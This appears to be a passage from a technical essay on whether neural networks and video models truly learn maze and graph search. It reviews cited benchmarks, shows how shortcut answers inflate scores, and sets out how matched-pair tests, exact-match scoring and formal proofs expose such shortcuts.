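If the steps matter, so might the form in which a model learns to write them. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*, compared several forms in November 2025. They began with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for text and images that solved fewer than 10% of 4×4 mazes, and trained copies of it on mazes of 4×4 to 6×6 cells. Each copy first imitated 8,000 written solutions in one style:

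- directions in words, such as "north" and "east";
- the image coordinates of each cell, with comments and some deliberate wrong turns that the text then corrects;
- lines drawn on the picture, which the model looks at again after each step;
- or only the list of cells on the path, with no explanation.

All the copies were then trained on 20,000 more mazes, with a reward for valid paths. Those first trained to imitate solutions eventually solved every training maze. The copies that drew on the picture learned fastest, in about half as many steps as those that used words, but did not reach a higher final score. The copies that used only a list of cells generalised best across maze sizes, including to unseen 7×7 mazes.

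This seems to conflict with MazeBench, where more reasoning meant more solved mazes, but maze size may explain the difference. A model that writes only the cells on the path has to choose the right branch at each junction without writing down the alternatives. In a 7×7 maze most wrong branches are short, so the network can probably rule them out. On much larger mazes, it would have no way to correct a wrong turn. Du and colleagues tested size generalisation only from 36 cells to 49, so their results don't show whether the method fails at those sizes.

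### Video models

A video model can show a solution by generating a video in which a ball or figure moves through the maze. *Reasoning via Video* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, November 2025) introduced VR-Bench, a benchmark of such tasks. The table gives the percentage of regular mazes in which the moving object reached the goal, and the percentage in which it followed the shortest path exactly.

| Model | Reached the goal | Followed the shortest path |
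|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 75.0 | 1.4 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Veo 3.1 Pro | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| Wan2.2 (5B), before extra training | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Wan2.2 (5B), after extra training | 76.4 | 33.3 |

The middle column is a poor measure of path tracing, because it counts any video in which the object reaches its destination. In many videos the ball went through walls, vanished and reappeared elsewhere, or moved through a maze whose layout changed during the video.

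Wan and colleagues trained the small Wan2.2 model on videos of correct solutions, which produced the gain in the last row. They report that this training carries over from easier mazes to harder ones, and to new visual styles and other types of maze, which is some evidence of a reusable skill. However, the harder mazes are only a little larger (for example, 7×7 instead of 5×5), and the trained model still left the shortest path in two out of three regular mazes.

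In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) studied when a video model settles on a route through a maze. The models start from random noise and turn it into a video over a series of steps, 40 for the larger Wan2.2 model. They decoded the unfinished video after each step. The mazes were grids of 4×4 to 10×10 squares in which a figure must reach a gift without entering any lake squares.

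On the 4×4 grids, the pattern of movement after five steps was already 93% similar to the final one. The remaining steps sharpened the picture but hardly changed the route. When Newman and colleagues added noise again partway through and had the model finish again, the route differed by at most 25% on their measure, compared with 68% for videos that began from different noise. The random starting noise therefore largely determines the route, before the model can do much to check it against the lakes.

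Path length predicted failure far better than the number of lakes did, and success dropped sharply for paths longer than 12 steps. Opposite corners are at least 10 steps apart in a 6×6 grid and 18 in a 10×10 grid. With the goal in the far corner, the large model solved 27.5% of 6×6 grids and no 10×10 grids, even with many attempts.

Newman and colleagues used the early choice of route to save computation. They started many videos, ran each for a few steps, and continued only those with promising early routes. To cover longer paths, they started a new video from the last frame of a successful one. On long mazes, accuracy rose from 7% to 67%. They take this as a sign that video models reason better than people had thought. But the program that selects the videos is given the positions of the figure, the goal and the lakes, and it discards routes that spend time in the lakes. The model may instead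 be guessing, with the program doing much of the checking. On 10×10 grids, videos chosen at random succeeded 1.8% of the time, compared with 9.9% for those the program chose.

In 2026, Ge and colleagues tested whether video models follow a puzzle's rules throughout a solution. They collected 1,890 videos from six models on three puzzles, one of which requires rotating pieces of pipe until all of them connect to a source. The best model on that puzzle ended 35.2% of its videos with every pipe connected, but none of the 1,890 videos followed the rules from start to finish. In nearly all the pipe videos, pieces changed into other kinds of pipe.

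## How can a test be built so that a shortcut cannot pass it?

On many random graphs, a program that answers "connected" without looking at any edges is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore need to know how the obvious shortcuts score on a test before they can interpret a network's score.

### What "always connected" scores on random graphs

Let c be the average degree in a large random graph. If c is above 1, the graph has one big component and many tiny ones. Suppose the big component holds a share s of the nodes. A node lies outside it only if all the node's neighbours do. On average a node has c × s neighbours in the big component, and the chance that it has none is e^(−cs). This gives

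s = 1 − e^(−cs)

If the big component contains a fraction s of the nodes, two randomly chosen nodes both lie in it with probability s², and almost no other pairs are connected. A model that always answers "connected" therefore scores about s² on a test scored by the fraction of pairs answered correctly.

| Average degree c | Share of nodes in the big component | Score of "always connected" |
|---|---|---|
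| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

The two answers are equally common when c is about 1.74. At that density, a constant answer is right only half the time, but the degree rule would still do much better than guessing. The big component holds 71% of the nodes, and the probability that a node belongs to it is 71% if the node has one edge, 91% if it has two, and 97% if it has three.

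Larger graphs can make a connectivity test easier. Minder and colleagues point out that the average degree grows with the graph if the edge probability stays fixed. At a probability of 0.1, the average degree is 1.9 in a 20-node graph and 9.9 in a 100-node graph, where practically every pair of nodes is connected by a path.

Distances also barely grow as the graph gets larger. Each step of a search reaches about c times as many new nodes as the last, so the search covers the big component in roughly ln n / ln c steps. With c = 5, that is about 4 steps for 1,000 nodes and 9 for a million. In a ring, the furthest node is 500 steps away for 1,000 nodes and 500,000 for a million.

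If the edge probability stays fixed, distances between nodes can shrink as graphs grow. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* that most graph tasks in the CLRS benchmark use an edge probability of 0.5. At that density, a 16-node graph has on average about one pair of nodes more than two steps apart, but only about one 64-node graph in 55,000 has any such pair. The benchmark's test graphs therefore do not require longer searches than its training graphs, even though they are four times as large.

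### Scoring pairs and scoring whole graphs

Exact-match scoring removes some of this inflation. On random graphs of 100 nodes with an average degree of 5, answering "connected" for every pair gets about 99% of pairs right, but it gets a whole graph right only if no node is cut off, which happens in about 55% of graphs. With 1,000 nodes and the same average degree, it still gets 99% of pairs right but only about 0.1% of graphs. Exact-match scoring therefore penalizes the constant answer much more on large graphs than on small ones.

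Comparing the two kinds of score also shows how a network's errors are distributed. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a graph neural network on 16-node graphs where every node had degree 4 and tested it on 32-node graphs where every node had degree 8. The last column gives the share of graphs that would be entirely correct if the errors were scattered at random.

| Task | Nodes right (%) | Graphs right (%) | Expected if errors were scattered (%) |
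|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths (Bellman–Ford) | 99.5 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| Strongly connected components | 94.5 | 65.6 | 16.1 |
| Depth-first search | 74.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The shortest-path errors look like occasional random slips. The errors on strongly connected components are concentrated in about a third of the graphs, so a researcher should look for something those graphs have in common.

Mahdavi and colleagues also changed size and degree separately. On depth-first search, networks were right on 3.7% of graphs when only the size grew and on 81.6% when only the degree changed. For one method of finding spanning trees, the pattern reversed, with 53.2% and 4.5%. *GraphBench* changes both the size and the generator between training and test, which makes the test demanding, but a failure could come from either change.

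A test also needs enough graphs to catch a shortcut that fails only occasionally. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) uses 32 test examples for tasks that label nodes or edges. A network that fails on one graph in eleven would have about a 5% chance of getting all 32 right.

### A 97.56% score with two correct programs

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) checked networks by proof as well as by testing. In one task, the network must decide whether a directed path of one to six edges leads from one node to another. It could use earlier networks that solved the problem for two and four edges, so it only had to learn how to combine them. Hara and Watanabe trained ten copies on graphs of 10 to 40 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 500 nodes.

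Together the ten copies labelled 97.56% of the test pairs correctly. The checker proved that two copies were correct on every graph and found counterexamples for the other eight.

| Nodes in the test graph | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs right (%) | 81.3 | 88.4 | 94.3 | 96.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 |

The rise comes from the density of the graphs, so it is not evidence of size generalisation. The edge probability varied between 0 and 0.3 at every size, so a typical 500-node graph has about 75 edges leaving each node, and every node can be reached within six steps. The correct answer was "reachable" for all 9,980,000 pairs at that size, so a program that always gave this answer would also have scored 100%.

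Pooling the pairs made the problem worse. A 500-node graph has 249,500 ordered pairs and a 10-node graph has 90, so four large graphs per copy supplied 40% of all the test pairs. Without them, the pooled score falls to 95.9%. Hara and Watanabe recorded only the total number of errors at each size, so they can say only that between 22% and 90% of the test graphs were entirely right. Recording the errors for each graph would have given the exact percentage.

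In the first part of the proof, a program translates the network into a logical formula by calculating, for each case the formula distinguishes, a range that must contain the network's output. In a simpler task, deciding whether a person has a father, the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 if there is no father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 if there is one. A negative output means "no", so the network is right for a family of any size.

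The program then compares the formula with the correct rule. If the two disagreed on some huge graph, they would also disagree on a small graph containing only the few nodes that the formula mentions, so checking a finite list of small graphs is enough to compare them on all graphs. One of the two correct networks had learned "at most four steps, or two steps and then four", while the rule that generated the labels had the four steps first.

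A network can get a perfect test score and still be wrong on some inputs. In the same study, each node was red with probability 0.25, and some networks had to decide whether a node had exactly one or exactly two outgoing edges. Two of these networks made no errors in validation or testing, but their formulas also required at least one node in the graph not to be red. Only about one in a million random ten-node graphs is entirely red. Hara and Watanabe built such graphs by hand, and both networks failed on them.

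A checker that tests only general properties can also miss errors. In a side experiment, networks were trained either to reverse edges or to ignore their direction. One checker verified only that adding an edge never changed a "yes" to a "no" and, for the second task, that the order of the two nodes did not matter. A network that always answers "yes" satisfies both properties. When the violations this checker found were fed back into training, it accepted all 20 networks, but 12 of them were wrong.

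### Mazes at the critical density

*Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks* (Ringel and de Bem, 2018) uses mazes that do get harder with size. Each square of a grid is randomly open or closed, and the network must decide whether a path leads from a random start to the centre. Unlike in the looped mazes described earlier, some open squares may not be connected to others.

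A random maze's difficulty depends on the share of squares that are open. Below about 0.593, the chance of a path falls exponentially with distance, so "unsolvable" is nearly always right for a distant start. Above 0.593, the chance levels off at a constant. Exactly at this critical share, a tenfold increase in distance reduces the chance of a path by only 38%, and the typical shortest path becomes about 13 times as long. According to Ringel and de Bem, the typical maze gets harder as the grid grows only at this critical share.

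They also wrote down weights with which a convolutional network performs breadth-first search exactly, provided that one weight, λ, is at least about 9.727. Each layer marks the open squares next to those already marked. If λ is slightly too small, the network still gives the right answer on most mazes. Errors start only in large areas with no walls, where faint signals in neighbouring squares reinforce one another until the network marks squares that the search has not reached. The false marks then spread through everything connected to that area, so an unsolvable maze can look solvable.

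Such areas are rare. A 16×16 maze contains an open block of 5×5 squares about once in 3,300 mazes, and one of 6×6 squares about once in 1.2 million. As λ approaches the right value, the remaining error appears only in ever rarer mazes, so only those mazes can correct it. Ringel and de Bem show that this keeps the training loss smooth near the exact solution, even for very large mazes. But it also means a network can be perfect on a finite set of mazes and fail badly on a larger set that includes a bigger open area.

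The trained networks seldom came near the exact solution. On 16×16 mazes, three of seven runs with positive initial weights learned a form of breadth-first search that spreads in a checkerboard pattern. It had an error of about 9%, compared with 50% for guessing, because the pattern sometimes skips the exit. When the initial weights could be negative, 14 runs never got the error below 44%. These networks had learned that mazes with many walls near the centre are less likely to be solvable, and they ignored the start.

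To remove this clue, Ringel and de Bem paired each maze with five starts from which it was solvable and five from which it was not, so the maze alone gave no information about the answer. The networks trained on these data did no better than guessing, which showed that they had not learned to search even with the shortcut removed.

### Matched pairs

This arrangement also makes a good test, because a rule that ignores the start gives the same answer for all ten versions of a maze and so gets exactly half of them right. Mahdavi and colleagues used a similar idea for bridges, the edges whose removal splits a component. Their best network scored over 98% on the benchmark's 64-node graphs, but nearly all the bridges in those graphs belonged to chains hanging off one well-connected group, so a network could find them by looking for such chains.

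Mahdavi and colleagues then built 1,000 pairs of graphs. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joins two dense groups, so that edge is a bridge. In the other, a second edge also joins the groups, so the first one is no longer a bridge. The network was right about both graphs in only seven pairs.

The two graphs in each pair differ only in the second edge, which matters only because it creates a second route between the groups. A rule based on the graph's general look therefore cannot tell them apart. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, but a network that gave the same answer for both graphs would get none. The score of 0.7% suggests that the second edge hardly ever changed the network's answer in the right direction.

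Researchers can also weaken a good test by using it to choose a network. On the bridge task, the score on larger graphs rose from about 30% to over 90% after the score on training-sized graphs was already almost perfect, so researchers could not use training-sized graphs to decide which saved version to keep. If a researcher chooses the version that does best on the harder graphs, the final score needs to come from other graphs that were not used to make the choice.

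### Known shortcuts and the inputs that expose them

| Shortcut | Input that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Always answer "connected" | equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs |
| Judge two nodes by their degrees | two separate cliques, or two separate chains |
| Answer "no" only if the start has no edge out or the target has no edge in | one ring against two rings of half the size |
| Judge whether there is a cycle by counting edges | a path of six nodes against a triangle with a two-edge tail and one isolated node |
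| Compare the number of cells in a maze with the number of openings | a maze in two pieces, one of which contains a loop |
| Search a few steps and then guess | a wrong branch as long as the right one |
| Fill in dead ends | a maze with a loop |
| Count walls near the exit | the same maze with different starts |
| Treat every hanging chain as a row of bridges | two dense groups joined by one edge, then by two |
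| Treat a high degree as a sign that the search has arrived | a long chain of cliques |
| Call a node unreachable if its distance is large | the same graph with much heavier edges |
| Store coordinates for one fixed graph | the same graph with one more edge |
| Require at least one node that is not red | a graph whose nodes are all red |

Most of these inputs change the correct answer while keeping the misleading clue the same. For example, the path and the triangle with a tail both have six nodes and five edges. But the list covers only shortcuts that someone has already thought of. Nobody would have tried an all-red graph on a network that counts edges without first reading the network's formula.

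### Three grades of evidence

Matching an algorithm's outputs is the weakest evidence that a network uses it, especially on inputs where different algorithms agree, as they often do. Mahdavi and colleagues note that breadth-first and depth-first search give identical answers on a tree, where every node points to its neighbour on the way to the root. Matching outputs are much stronger evidence on inputs where the candidate methods differ, such as the looped mazes that Knutson and colleagues used.

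Matching intermediate states is stronger evidence because it rules out methods that reach the same answer in a different way. Ringel and de Bem could watch the marked area spread from the start, and the checkerboard pattern also explained the remaining errors. But the match may hold only on the inputs examined. The six networks that followed breadth-first search on every training graph marked nodes too early on chains of cliques. A state can also contain information that the network never uses, as results from classifiers trained on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's states suggested.

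Causal tests deal with this second problem by changing part of the network or its training and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. For example, Ye and colleagues filtered their training graphs by diameter. Hara and Watanabe switched off each earlier network that a new one was supposed to use, and the errors rose in every case. Such tests can show that a mechanism matters on the inputs examined, but the mechanism may still fail on others.

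Only a proof covers every input, but Hara and Watanabe's proofs assume exact arithmetic, and real computers round numbers. The proofs also need a correct rule to compare the network with, which exists for reachability but not for most tasks. A network without a proof may still be correct. Of 140 networks across all their tasks, the checker proved 96 correct, found counterexamples for 18, and could not decide on 26, at least one of which had learned the correct rule in a form that the checker could not simplify. So far such proofs exist only for small networks with a special design, so researchers who study ordinary transformers have to rely on causal tests and well-chosen inputs.

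### Which changes are fair?

One objection is that an examiner can always find an input strange enough to make any network fail. If so, a failure on unusual graphs may show only that the graphs were unusual, and someone has to decide which changes to the graphs are fair.

The algorithm being tested largely determines which test inputs are fair. Breadth-first search is correct on every finite graph, whatever its size, density or numbering, so a network that has learned it should not perform worse when any of these change. Dead-end filling is correct only on mazes without loops, so a looped maze is a fair test of whether a network can find paths in general, but not of whether it has learned dead-end filling. Hara and Watanabe explicitly state which graphs a proof must cover. These include the all-red graph, which therefore counts as a counterexample however rarely it would occur by chance.

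A fair test must also stay within the network's capacity. The two chains that Ye and colleagues used were short enough for a two-layer network to solve, so its failure on them came from training. A failure on chains of 50 nodes would have shown only that the network was too shallow.

Some apparent failures of size generalisation come from how the input is encoded. In the benchmark that Mahdavi and colleagues studied, each node's number is divided by the size of the graph, so the nodes of a 16-node graph are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A network that performed depth-first search perfectly on such graphs failed on a graph made up of the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, whose numbers all lie between 0 and 0.25. This is still a fair test, since depth-first search needs only the order of the numbers, but the failure was not caused by a larger graph.

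The training data can also make a test unfair. If every training graph is a tree, nothing in the data distinguishes breadth-first from depth-first search, and Mahdavi and colleagues argue that we should not then expect the network to generalise correctly to other graphs. The same is true of mazes without loops. A failure on looped mazes shows which method the network learned, but it might have learned another one from better data.

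Researchers have to make some choices that don't follow from any algorithm, and they can make them before they see the results. Breadth-first search takes a list of edges, so its correctness doesn't determine how crowded a picture of a graph can be before misreading it becomes a failure of vision rather than of search. It also doesn't determine how many steps a network may run, or how many wrong pixels are acceptable in a maze of 10,000 cells.
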